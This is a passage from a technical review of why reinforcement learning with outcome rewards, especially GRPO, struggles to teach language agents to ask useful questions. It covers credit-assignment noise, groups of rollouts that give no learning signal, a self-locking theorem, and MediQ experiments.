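Longer rollouts make the noise worse. The update adds up one term per turn, and GRPO multiplies all of these terms by the same advantage. If only one question matters, each further turn adds noise but no signal. *SocialRL* (2026), which studies multi-turn dialogue, approximates the variance of GRPO's update over $M$ turns, before division by the standard deviation of the rewards, as

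$$V_M\approx\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q_m+d_m)$$

Here $q_m$ is the variance at turn $m$ that PPO would also have, and $d_m$ is the extra variance that GRPO has because its baseline does not match the situation at that turn. If the average of $q_m$ does not shrink towards zero as dialogues get longer, the total variance grows at least in proportion to the number of turns. Going from 8 turns to 64 would then multiply the variance by about eight, and the agent would need about eight times as many rollouts to learn equally reliably from one decisive question. But GRPO's disadvantage relative to PPO would not necessarily grow, because it depends on the ratio of $d_m$ to $q_m$.

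*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) goes further, stating that the variance of final returns after the same action can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can't happen with a reward of 0 or 1, because its variance never exceeds 0.25. The paper's analysis of rare actions is more relevant here because it applies to decisive questions that the agent hardly ever asks. An action with a very low probability produces a disproportionately large gradient, which magnifies any noise in its credit.

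### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, one that asked seven good questions before making a mistake gets no credit, just like one that asked nothing. Rollouts also get no credit when all eight succeed, whether they asked one well-chosen question or six redundant ones.

If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ gives no signal is

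$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of success per rollout | No signal, groups of 3 | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 86% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 73% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 52% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 43% | 0.1% |

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to define medium difficulty as a success rate between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both successes and failures. Outside this range the signal can fade quickly. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of one training run.

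Hard information-seeking tasks tend to fall outside this range because success requires several things to go right in the same rollout. Suppose an agent asks the decisive question in 10% of rollouts and uses the reply correctly in half of those. If it can't succeed any other way, its success rate is 5%, and about two-thirds of its groups of eight rollouts contain no successes and so provide no training signal.

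In multiple-choice tasks, by contrast, an agent that guesses among four diagnoses succeeds 25% of the time, so only about 10% of its groups of eight give no signal. But those successes are due to luck, and training reinforces whatever questions the agent asked before guessing.

In one of Wang and colleagues' runs of the 3B model, every rollout failed in 3,285 of 8,192 groups (40%), and the outcome reward supplied no gradient for those groups. This run also used their extra credit for evidence, so the share under plain GRPO may have been different. If every question had had the same 40% chance of success, fewer than 2% of groups would have failed completely. The failures must therefore have been concentrated on particular questions. By the measure of the extra evidence signal, there was still something to learn in 97.8% of the failed groups, because it separated some searches from others.

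When only a few attempts succeed, the training signal is very noisy. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, the entire positive part of the update comes from that transcript, so any wasted questions in it are reinforced too. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) formalizes this argument and concludes that few successes mean a low signal-to-noise ratio.

It is less clear how much the silent groups hold back performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. This is weak evidence of causation, because a model that improves for any reason will have fewer problems with no correct rollout.

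*Selective Rollout* (2026) describes two algorithms that avoid wasting computation on uniform groups. DAPO discards these groups once they have finished and samples new tasks to replace them. GRESO tries to predict which tasks will produce uniform groups and skips those tasks. Both keep the training batch full of useful comparisons, but neither teaches the agent anything about the tasks it drops. If the tasks that most require information seeking always fail, dropping them shifts training towards tasks that require less of it. *What Broke & Why* recommends tracking the share of uniform groups from the first training step, because learning can stop while the other training curves still look healthy.

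### Whether a final reward is inherently weaker

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a final reward is not inherently worse for training than step-level feedback. They study *offline* learning, in which the learner receives a fixed set of past rollouts and can't collect more. Each rollout comes with its total reward, which they assume is the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps.

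The method first fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. Any algorithm designed for step-level rewards can then train on these estimates. The danger is that errors can cancel. The fitted function might give one step 0.3 too much and a later step 0.3 too little, and the total would still be right.

Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen often in states that appear frequently in the data. Many rollouts reach such a state by different routes and continue to different endings. If the errors before the state varied a lot between routes, no single set of later errors could cancel them all, and some totals would be wrong. So if the totals are accurate, the partial sums before and after the state must be fairly stable.

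The resulting theorem bounds the error in estimating the value of any policy $\pi$ from $n$ rollouts of $H$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the value implied by the fitted step rewards and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The horizon $H$ enters only as a power, so the extra cost of having only totals is polynomial in the number of steps and not exponential.

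The amount of data the bound requires grows in proportion to the *coverage* term $C(\pi)$. This term is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there and how often the policy that collected the data did so. If a better agent would ask about medication in half its rollouts and the old agent asked in 1%, the ratio is at least 50, so the bound requires at least 50 times as much data as it would with perfect coverage. If the old agent never asked, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

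Coverage is also hard to achieve for language agents. The theorem is most useful when many rollouts pass through the same state, but a language model's state is normally the whole text so far, which two rollouts seldom share. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related training method, that coverage of states then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. The probability ratio between two policies over a whole trajectory can grow exponentially with the number of turns. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take its preferred action at each turn, it is $2^8=256$ times as likely to produce the full sequence of preferred actions over eight turns, and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ times as likely over 64 turns.

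The theorem also uses "process supervision" more narrowly than most engineers do, to mean seeing the step rewards that add up to the total. In the medical task, the true reward is zero at every turn except the last, so seeing the reward at every turn gives no more information than seeing the final score. A label that marks a question as useful adds information about the task, and the theorem doesn't compare final rewards with labels of that kind.

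Later results show how much depends on these assumptions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the positive result to agents that collect their own data, under a related coverage condition. But they also construct a family of two-step problems in which the number of episodes needed grows roughly as $d^2$ with step rewards and exponentially in $d$ with final rewards alone, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the reward function. Learning from final rewards can therefore be hard even over a short horizon, because adding two rewards together can hide the structure that made each of them easy to learn.

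In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how much extra data learning from totals requires in the offline case. When the total is a sum of step rewards, learning from totals takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ rollouts to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, compared with a known lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for step rewards. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the $H^4$ scaling. The extra factor of $H$ is substantial for an agent that takes 64 steps, but the number of rollouts still grows only polynomially with $H$.

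Learning from a final reward can take far more rollouts when success requires every step to be right. In one example from Ren and Xie, which works like a combination lock, a rollout has $H$ steps with two possible actions at each, and it earns a reward only if every action is correct. Random rollouts cover both actions well at every step, but almost all of them fail, and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. For 20 steps, Ren and Xie's bound implies that getting reasonably close to the best policy takes more than 260,000 rollouts. With a label on each step, a handful of rollouts would be enough to find the right action at most positions.

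Some information-seeking tasks resemble this lock. In the question about a film director's nationality, for example, the second search depends on the first. The resemblance is only partial, because agents start with guesses far better than random and a task often has several routes to the answer.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion by a different argument. It assumes that each step preserves at most a fraction $\eta<1$ of the difference between a good and a bad earlier step. The number of final results needed to evaluate step $t$ then grows at least as fast as $(1/\eta)^{H-t}$. In one of Emadi's examples, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end if $\eta=0.9$, but only about 32 if $\eta=0.7$. Sampling more rollouts from the same starting point helps little, since doubling the number of results extends the range by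 fewer than seven steps when $\eta=0.9$. Correlation between rollouts limits the benefit further. With a correlation of 0.25, no number of rollouts provides more information than four independent ones.

This does not contradict Jia and colleagues, because Emadi's setting violates their coverage condition. It is less clear how far it applies to questioning a patient. Once the agent learns a fact, that fact stays in the conversation, so the effect of asking fades mainly if the agent would have asked later anyway or if it ignores the reply. A decisive question that the agent rarely asks may therefore have a more lasting effect on the result than Emadi's examples suggest.

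### The algorithm and the reward

These theorems show that equal credit comes from the algorithm rather than from the final reward itself. Jia and colleagues conclude that any performance gap between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from algorithmic limitations. Their method pools the whole dataset to estimate what each step contributed, while GRPO compares a few rollouts of one task, so a guarantee for their method doesn't carry over to GRPO.

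One can also build step-level signals from final rewards alone. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's true advantage function as a step reward leads to the same best policy as the original reward. One can estimate this function by running further rollouts from a given point and comparing how they end, although this takes extra computation. GRPO can also use step-level rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that end at or after it.

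Experiments that change only the final score suggest that making it more detailed doesn't help much by itself. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on TravelPlanner, in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and other details before writing an itinerary. One reward was 1 only if the plan met every constraint. Another also gave partial credit for each constraint the plan met. Both scored only the finished plan, and GRPO spread each reward evenly over the rollout.

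| Success on test cases | Before reinforcement learning | Success-only reward | Reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| 3B | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| 7B | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% |

The two rewards differed by less than two points at every size. The large gains also show that models can learn even when every step gets equal credit and many groups provide no learning signal. At a uniform success rate of 6.9%, all eight attempts would fail in more than half of the groups, yet the 1.5B model still improved almost fivefold. The models had first imitated about 1,200 successful rollouts, which probably helped by giving them some successes to build on. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the agents' searches improved, so these results concern only task performance.

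Equal credit is also unlikely to be the whole explanation for decoupling. Zou and colleagues found the clearest case in PPO, whose value function can give different turns different credit. In practice, the value function may make little difference. Emadi cites earlier experiments in which value networks trained on outcome rewards made nearly constant predictions for early steps, and argues that these can be the best possible predictions when early steps in the data barely affect the result. A value function can't learn that a question is useful unless rollouts that include it end better, and they won't if the agent ignores the reply.

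## Why asking and using the answer hold each other back

A better question improves a diagnosis only if the agent uses the patient's reply, and the agent can learn to use replies only if its questions get useful information. This mutual dependence is the core of the self-locking hypothesis.

A toy model shows how it can slow training. The model is only an illustration and does not describe any real agent. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent asks the useful question and $u$ the chance that it uses the reply correctly. Let $c$ be its success rate from guessing and $g$ the gain when it does both things right. Then

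$$P(\text{success})=c+g\,q\,u,\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial q}=g\,u,\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial u}=g\,q$$

The benefit of asking better is proportional to how well the agent uses replies, and the benefit of using replies better is proportional to how well it asks. With $c=0.25$ and $g=0.6$, the numbers look like this:

| Asks well ($q$) | Uses the reply ($u$) | Success rate | Gradient for $q$ | Gradient for $u$ |
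|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.6% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 30.4% | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 30.4% | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 73.6% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

An agent that is weak at both skills gains almost nothing by improving either one.

This agent learns slowly but never gets completely stuck. Both gradients stay positive unless one of the chances is exactly zero, and each improvement strengthens the other gradient. Learning can still take very long, because a language model computes its probabilities from underlying scores, and changing the score of a rare action barely changes its probability. If both skills start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, gradient ascent on these scores takes about 70 times as long to bring them to 0.5. Part of that delay is the usual difficulty of learning a rare action, but most of it comes from the coupling. If one skill starts at 0.01 and the other is perfect,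 the weak skill reaches 0.5 about 48 times faster than when both start at 0.01.

Real tasks can link the two skills more closely, because the best next question often depends on the last reply. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) constructs tasks with $d$ turns in which an agent that uses its current belief always succeeds, but any agent that ignores it succeeds with probability at most $2^{1-d}$, which is under 1% for eight turns. In tasks like these, an agent that tracks its beliefs badly will also choose bad questions.

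### A useful question that earns no credit

Suppose that four of eight rollouts of the insomnia case include the useful question about mood. The agent ignores the reply and guesses among the four drugs, and one rollout succeeds in each half. The advantages under GRPO are again +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure, so the question's average credit is

$$\frac{1.73-3(0.58)}{4}\approx 0$$

The four rollouts without the question also average zero, so on average training does not favour asking. If the agent had used the replies well, three of the four rollouts with the question might have succeeded, compared with one of the four without it. Each success would then get +1 and each failure −1, so the rollouts with the question would average +0.5.

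When an agent only occasionally uses the replies it gets, asking a useful question raises its success rate only slightly. In the toy model with $u=0.1$, rollouts with the useful question succeed 31% of the time and rollouts without it 25%. It takes about 450 rollouts of each kind for this difference to reach two standard errors. With $u=0.9$, the success rates are 79% and 25%, and about five rollouts of each kind are enough. The difference is nine times as large, and the number of rollouts needed falls about 90-fold because it is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

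Nath and colleagues prove that any advantage calculated only from a rollout's total reward must be wrong for some turns if turns of different value can lead to the same total. This would hold even for an agent that used every reply perfectly, so it supports the argument that credit from a single rollout is noisy, but not the argument that asking and using the answer hold each other back.

### Changing the belief updates while holding the questions fixed

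Zou and colleagues tested one direction of the coupling with Qwen2.5-7B, on MediQ and on preference estimation with two attributes. They kept the questions and replies fixed and changed only the method for turning replies into beliefs. They compared the agent's own belief updates with stronger ones from hand-written rules or a frontier reasoning model.

The correlation between action-selection scores and final reward was weak with the agent's own belief updates and substantially higher with the stronger ones. The questions and replies were identical, so the difference must have come from the belief updates. In terms of the toy model, the stronger updates raised $u$ and left $q$ unchanged.

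This is the best evidence that weak belief tracking hides the value of good questions. It doesn't show that weak tracking kept the questions from improving in training, because the agent wasn't trained with the stronger updates. The gradient also depends on how much a good question raises the chance of success, which a correlation doesn't measure. A more direct test would train only the agent's questions, with a strong, fixed method updating beliefs from the replies, and check whether a final reward was enough to improve the questions.

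The evidence that weak questions also lead to weak belief tracking is weaker. When Zou and colleagues tested their fix, AReW, with training hints about the questions alone, belief-tracking scores rose too. This is expected under the hypothesis, but the scores would also rise if the agent received more informative replies and used them no better than before. Giving the agent the same set of replies before and after training could separate the two explanations.

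### What the self-locking theorem proves

Zou and colleagues also prove a theorem about how quickly an agent can leave a state in which both skills are weak. They track $\Psi(b)=b(s^*)$, the probability that a belief $b$ gives to the true hidden state $s^*$, and define two indices from it:

$$I_{\text{AS}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(\bar b_H)-\Psi(\bar b_0)\big],\qquad C_{\text{BT}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\max\big(\Psi(b_{t+1})-\Psi(b_t),\,0\big)\right]$$

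The action-selection index $I_{\text{AS}}$ measures how much a perfect Bayesian reasoner would learn if it chose questions as the agent does. The bars mark that reasoner's beliefs. The belief-tracking index $C_{\text{BT}}$ adds up the agent's own belief updates towards the truth and leaves out updates away from it.

For example, suppose a perfect reasoner's belief in the correct diagnosis would rise from 0.25 to 0.40. $I_{\text{AS}}$ is that gain, 0.15. If the agent's own belief goes from 0.25 to 0.35, then to 0.30 and then to 0.32, $C_{\text{BT}}$ is the sum of the upward steps, 0.10 and 0.02. That sum is 0.12, although the agent's net gain is only 0.07.

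$I_{\text{AS}}$ separates the two skills better than $C_{\text{BT}}$ does. It replaces the agent's updates with perfect ones, which removes the agent's updating errors. $C_{\text{BT}}$ still depends on the agent's questions, as do the measured belief-tracking scores. In the toy model, $C_{\text{BT}}$ corresponds more closely to the product $qu$ than to $u$.

The *self-locking region* contains every setting of the model's weights for which $I_{\text{AS}}\le\delta$ and $C_{\text{BT}}\le\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are chosen thresholds. Zou and colleagues split the policy gradient into one part for choosing actions and another for updating beliefs. Within the region, they bound how much each part can improve its own index in one update:

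$$\Delta^+ I_{\text{AS}}\le \alpha\eta\,C_{\text{BT}}+o(\eta),\qquad \Delta^+ C_{\text{BT}}\le \beta_I\eta\,I_{\text{AS}}+\beta_C\eta\,C_{\text{BT}}+o(\eta)$$

Here $\Delta^+$ is the size of an improvement, with any decline counted as zero, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ depend on the problem, and $o(\eta)$ stands for terms that are negligible when the learning rate is small. Zou and colleagues write the two bounds as a single inequality, with the constants in a matrix.

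The bound on action selection limits the improvement in questions to roughly $\alpha\eta\,C_{\text{BT}}$, so an agent that makes little progress from the replies it gets can improve its questions only slightly. The bound on belief tracking has two main terms. One depends on the current level of belief tracking, so this skill can improve a little even when the questions supply almost no information. Zou and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain why belief tracking rose slightly in their training runs while action selection did not.

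From these bounds they derive a minimum time to leave the region. With $m=\max(\alpha,\beta_I+\beta_C)$, the agent stays inside for at least

$$K=\left[\frac{1}{\eta m}\log\frac{\varepsilon+\rho\eta}{I_{\text{AS}}(\omega_0)+\rho\eta}\right]_+$$

updates, where $\omega_0$ is the starting set of weights, $\rho$ is a constant that covers the neglected terms and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The reasoning resembles compound interest. If the indices can grow by at most a factor of $1+\eta m$ per update, a small starting value needs many updates to become large.

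If $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\eta m=0.01$ and the correction $\rho\eta$ is negligible, an agent that starts with $I_{\text{AS}}=0.01$ needs at least 230 updates to escape, and one that starts at 0.001 needs at least 460. If $\eta m=0.1$ instead, the first agent needs at least 23. Since Zou and colleagues don't specify the constants, we can't use the theorem to determine whether an agent should have escaped in a run of 200 updates, like theirs.

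The theorem limits how fast the agent can improve during training, but it does not prove that the agent will fail permanently. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this in a remark, where they describe the result as showing the absence of a strong upward training signal. Their claim elsewhere that an agent in this state is unlikely to recover without intervention goes further than the theorem.

### How well the assumptions fit a language model

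| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The hidden state is fixed, and the same question always gets the same reply | True of the rule-based user in preference estimation, but only roughly true of a patient simulated by a language model |
| Expected reward depends only on the final belief in the truth, and changes smoothly with it | Doubtful when the agent picks its favourite option, since a belief of 0.4 wins against three rivals at 0.2 but loses to one at 0.6 |
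| Harmful belief updates are equally harmful after every question | Doubtful, because a confusing reply can mislead more than "I don't know" |
| No reply brings much more progress than the agent makes in an average rollout | Doubtful when the agent rarely asks the decisive question |
| No belief that the agent can reach leads to much more information than its questions usually supply | Doubtful when one reply suggests a series of useful follow-up questions |
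| Beliefs that give the truth similar probabilities have similar prospects | Doubtful, because one agent may be a single question away from the answer and another may not |
| Small changes to the weights have small, predictable effects on both indices | Standard, and reasonable for small updates |
| The gradients of the model's log-probabilities have an upper limit | Reasonable, but the limit may be very large |

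The bound on how fast the agent's questions can improve is weakest for rare, decisive questions, because the theorem assumes that the progress from a single reply is at most a constant times the average. Suppose the agent asks about medication in 1% of rollouts, and learning about the isoniazid raises its belief in the right diagnosis by 0.5. If no other question helps, the average progress $C_{\text{BT}}$ is 0.005. That one reply brings 100 times the average, so the constant must be at least 100. The theorem still holds, but $\alpha$ is proportional to the constant, so the bound becomes at least 100 times looser.

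The assumption about similar prospects also fits language models poorly. A language model keeps the whole conversation in its context, so a fact that doesn't change its belief at one turn may still help several turns later. Two agents that both give the right diagnosis a probability of 0.3 may have very different facts in context.

The proof relies on conditions beyond the listed assumptions. It assumes that the agent's future gains in belief never exceed what a perfect reasoner could get from the evidence, which rules out becoming more confident in the right answer by luck. The escape-time result requires that $C_{\text{BT}}$ start no higher than $I_{\text{AS}}$ and that $\delta$ be at least as large as $\varepsilon$. To bound the signal for action selection, the proof replaces the average reward with the reward at the average belief, which is exact only if reward rises linearly with belief.

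The proof also treats the agent's starting confidence as a fixed baseline and drops it from the bound on the belief-tracking signal. The bound therefore misses that an agent that often abandons a correct first impression can earn more reward by learning to keep it, even if both indices are near zero. $C_{\text{BT}}$ would not reflect that improvement, because it does not count steps away from the truth.

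The theorem divides the gradient into two parts and leaves out the side effects that an update to one skill has on the other. Including these side effects would change the matrix but still give a bound of the same form, because both parts of the gradient shrink as the indices shrink.

A bigger gap is that the theorem includes only two skills. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied three vision-language models that gather visual evidence before answering, such as by lifting cups to find a hidden object. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had just written that several answers were still possible, the models answered anyway 3 to 68% of the time before training.

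Sin and colleagues then trained the models with step-level rewards calculated from the exact probabilities of the possible answers. The rate of premature answers fell to between 0.1 and 2.2%, and performance improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the models gathered about as much evidence per step as before, and their written beliefs were not consistently more accurate. They had mainly learned when to stop, so performance can improve a lot through this third skill while action selection and belief tracking stay about the same. In the same experiments, models trained on final rewards performed worse on average than the untrained versions.

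### Whether normalization rescues a weak signal

GRPO's division by the standard deviation might seem to help when the signal is small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that separates GRPO's advantage from one that only subtracts a baseline. For rewards of 0 and 1, the effect of the division is easy to work out. Let $s_i$ be the direction in weight space that makes rollout $i$ more likely. The average update from a group is then

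$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i s_i=\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{success}}-\bar s_{\text{failure}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and the bars denote averages over the successful and failed rollouts. Without the division, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$.

Either way, the update depends on how the successes differ from the failures. In the example where the mood question earned no credit, it appeared in one of two successes and three of six failures, which is half of each. The difference between those rates is zero, and scaling leaves it at zero. Dividing by $\sigma$ enlarges a small real difference, but it also enlarges the random differences between rollouts by the same factor.

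Normalization can help when the signal is small merely because the rewards are on a small scale. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that its effect depends on how reliable the rewards are. When many responses have nearly equal scores from a noisy reward model, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise, and removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the responses. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. The diagnosis reward is noise-free in this sense because it correctly records whether the answer was right, but it is still a noisy measure of whether a question was useful.

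Other parts of the training objective can also outweigh a weak task signal. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted training tasks by how much the reward varied between rollouts of the same task. The gradient from the reward was larger on tasks with more variance. Training also used regularization, which keeps the model close to a reference model and its outputs varied. The gradient from regularization was about the same size for every task, so it dominated the update on tasks where the reward varied little.

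Their remedy is to train only on the tasks with the most reward variance, which helped in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. This filter would not detect the problem in the zero-credit example. Pure guessing among four diagnoses gives a reward variance of 0.19, three-quarters of the maximum for a reward of 0 or 1, so the filter could keep groups in which success depended entirely on luck.

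Zou and colleagues report that self-locking can still occur with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that limits updates using the probability of the whole response. They sampled only three rollouts per task with GRPO, so their result is a weak test of whether larger groups would help. More rollouts reduce noise, which rescaling does not, but in the toy model with $u=0.1$, detecting the benefit of one question would take hundreds of rollouts.

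### The same problem in meta-reinforcement learning

Researchers described this kind of coupling before they began training language model agents. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many related problems so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) calls the coupling a chicken-and-egg problem and gives the example of a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Finding the ingredients is useful only if the robot can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

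Learning to explore and learning to use what exploration reveals can hold each other back, as in a task where the agent takes one exploratory action and then one action for reward. Only one of the available exploratory actions is informative, and it reveals which later action will earn a reward. At first the agent doesn't know how to use this information, so it earns little even after exploring well. Training then assigns the informative action a low value, so the agent rarely takes it and gets little practice using what it reveals. The agent eventually learns, but only after many attempts.

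Their method, DREAM, breaks the dependence by training the two skills separately. During training, every problem has an identifying label. The agent learns to solve each problem from a compressed version of its label, without exploring first. The compression discards details that don't affect the reward. The agent then learns to explore by earning rewards for recovering the information that remains. Liu and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, DREAM needs fewer samples than end-to-end training by a factor that grows exponentially with task length.

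Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, criticize DREAM's reliance on these labels. The labels are arbitrary, so the part of the system that interprets them can't handle a new problem during training. This could make the method hard to use when every training problem is unique. Norman and Clune also train separate policies for exploring and exploiting, but they judge exploration by whether the exploiting policy then gets more reward.

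Norman and Clune also identify a worse form of the problem, in which training discourages exploration. In one test, an agent searches a dark room over ten episodes for hidden treasures and traps. The agent loses 1 point on average for each new object it explores, so exploring raises its total score only if it reliably returns to the treasures it finds, which an untrained agent doesn't do. Two standard methods, RL² and VariBAD, quickly learned to stand still. A third, HyperX, did the same once its bonus for exploring had faded, and training it for ten times as long didn't help. When the researchers removed the traps, all three methods learned to collect treasure.

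A small change to the toy model shows the difference. Suppose that misusing the reply to a good question lowers the chance of success by $h$:

$$P(\text{success})=c+q\,[\,g\,u-h(1-u)\,]$$

The gradient for asking is now negative whenever $u<h/(g+h)$. With $g=0.6$ and $h=0.2$, training discourages the useful question until the agent uses a quarter of the replies correctly. As the agent asks less, it gets less practice at using replies, so this version can become a true trap. The self-locking theorem excludes this case because it assumes that harmful belief updates are equally harmful after every question.

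Language models may sometimes be in this position. In the original MediQ tests, Li and colleagues found that models were less accurate when told to ask questions than when they answered immediately. This shows that extra interaction can lower accuracy even when the reward has no penalty for asking. The models may have asked poor questions or struggled with the longer conversation, so the result doesn't show that good questions hurt them.

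The agents in Norman and Clune's experiments were small networks trained from random weights, whereas a language model starts with some ability to ask questions and interpret replies. *REALM* (2020), which trains a language model together with a retriever that finds documents for it, shows why the starting point matters. If the retrieved documents are poor at first, the model learns to ignore them, so the retriever gets no meaningful gradient and can't improve. The researchers avoided this cycle by first training the retriever on a simpler task, finding the document that a given sentence came from.

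## When training tasks can be solved without seeking information

An agent may seek little information because doing so earns the most reward. Poor credit assignment and self-locking both keep an agent from finding a policy that earns more, but sometimes no such policy exists. If the opening description is usually enough for a correct diagnosis, or if every question reduces the reward, the agent maximizes its reward by asking very little. More accurate credit assignment would only help it learn this behavior faster.

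### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before, less the cost of learning it. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for training agents to ask clarifying questions, cites work by Howard from 1966 for this idea. If a decision $d$ earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the value of asking question $a$ is

$$\text{VoI}(a)=\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_d \Pr(d\text{ is right}\mid o)\Big]-\max_d \Pr(d\text{ is right})-c$$

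where $o$ is the reply and $c$ is the cost of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar calculation for an assistant that can either act on a request or ask about it first. It estimates the reward of acting once the answer has arrived and subtracts the cost of the question.

Suppose asking a question raises the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.75 but reduces the reward by 0.10. The value of asking is 0.75 − 0.70 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the best policy does not ask. In an unfamiliar setting, where the chance of success is only 0.30 without asking and still 0.75 with it, the value of asking is 0.75 − 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.35, so the agent should ask.

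An agent that can tell the two settings apart should ask only in the unfamiliar one. If it can't, the best policy depends on $f$, the share of training cases that are unfamiliar. Always asking earns 0.65 on average and never asking earns 0.70 − 0.40$f$, so always asking is better only if more than one case in eight is unfamiliar. Below that share, training favors never asking. If the agent later meets only unfamiliar cases, it will earn 0.30 when it could have earned 0.65 by asking.

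A reply can also change an agent's beliefs considerably without raising its expected reward. Suppose an agent gives its leading diagnosis a probability of 0.7, and a reply will move this to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. If several other diagnoses share the remaining probability, the agent will choose the same diagnosis either way and still be right 70% of the time on average. A reward for correct diagnoses therefore gives it no reason to ask the question.

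If asking carries no penalty, information can't hurt an agent that uses it perfectly, because the agent can always ignore the reply. But a small benefit is hard to learn from. A difference between 0.70 and 0.75 takes about 640 rollouts with the question and 640 without it to reach two standard errors, while a difference between 0.30 and 0.75 takes about eight of each. Tasks that the agent can mostly solve by guessing therefore teach it little about the value of asking.

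Costs can also teach an agent how much information to seek. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on simulated decision problems whose parameters it had to discover by acting. The only reward was a score for the whole episode. In one example, the untrained model inspected all 14 items at a cost of 134 and finished with −40.71 after costs. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, at a cost of 27, and finished with 66.29. Both results were 93.29 before costs, so the extra inspections didn't lead to a better outcome. In another example, the untrained model committed early, while the trained model probed all eight items first. These two examples don't show how often training improved the choice.

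*CaRT* (2025) makes economical questioning an explicit goal and trains agents to stop gathering information once they have enough to answer.

In preference estimation, the runs with step-level hints showed that better questions would have earned more reward, so the flat curve was a failure to learn rather than a correct response to the reward. It is less clear whether the same is true of the medical task.

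### A patient who answers "Unknown"

In MediQ, the agent sees the answer options from the start, along with the patient's age, gender and main complaint, and can use all of these to guess. In the insomnia case, two of the four drugs offered as answers are antidepressants, so the agent can suspect depression before the patient has answered any questions.

Before and after training with outcome rewards, Zou and colleagues tested how much their agents relied on the patient's replies by replacing each one with "Unknown" and leaving everything else unchanged.

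| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real replies | 41.25% | 61.00% |
| Accuracy with every reply "Unknown" | 30.50% | 55.50% |
| Loss from removing the replies | 10.75 points | 5.50 points |
| Belief consistency | 78.7 | 92.8 |

Belief consistency reflects how closely the agent sticks to its initial judgement. Zou and colleagues interpret its rise and the smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the agent had become stubborn and was relying less on interaction.

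In the second row, accuracy without any information from the patient rose by 25 points, more than the 19.75-point gain with real replies. The trained agent could therefore have improved entirely by guessing better from what it saw at the start. As guessing improves, the questions the agent already asks add less to its accuracy, so the reward gives it less incentive to improve them. This can happen even if the skills of guessing and asking questions don't interfere with each other.

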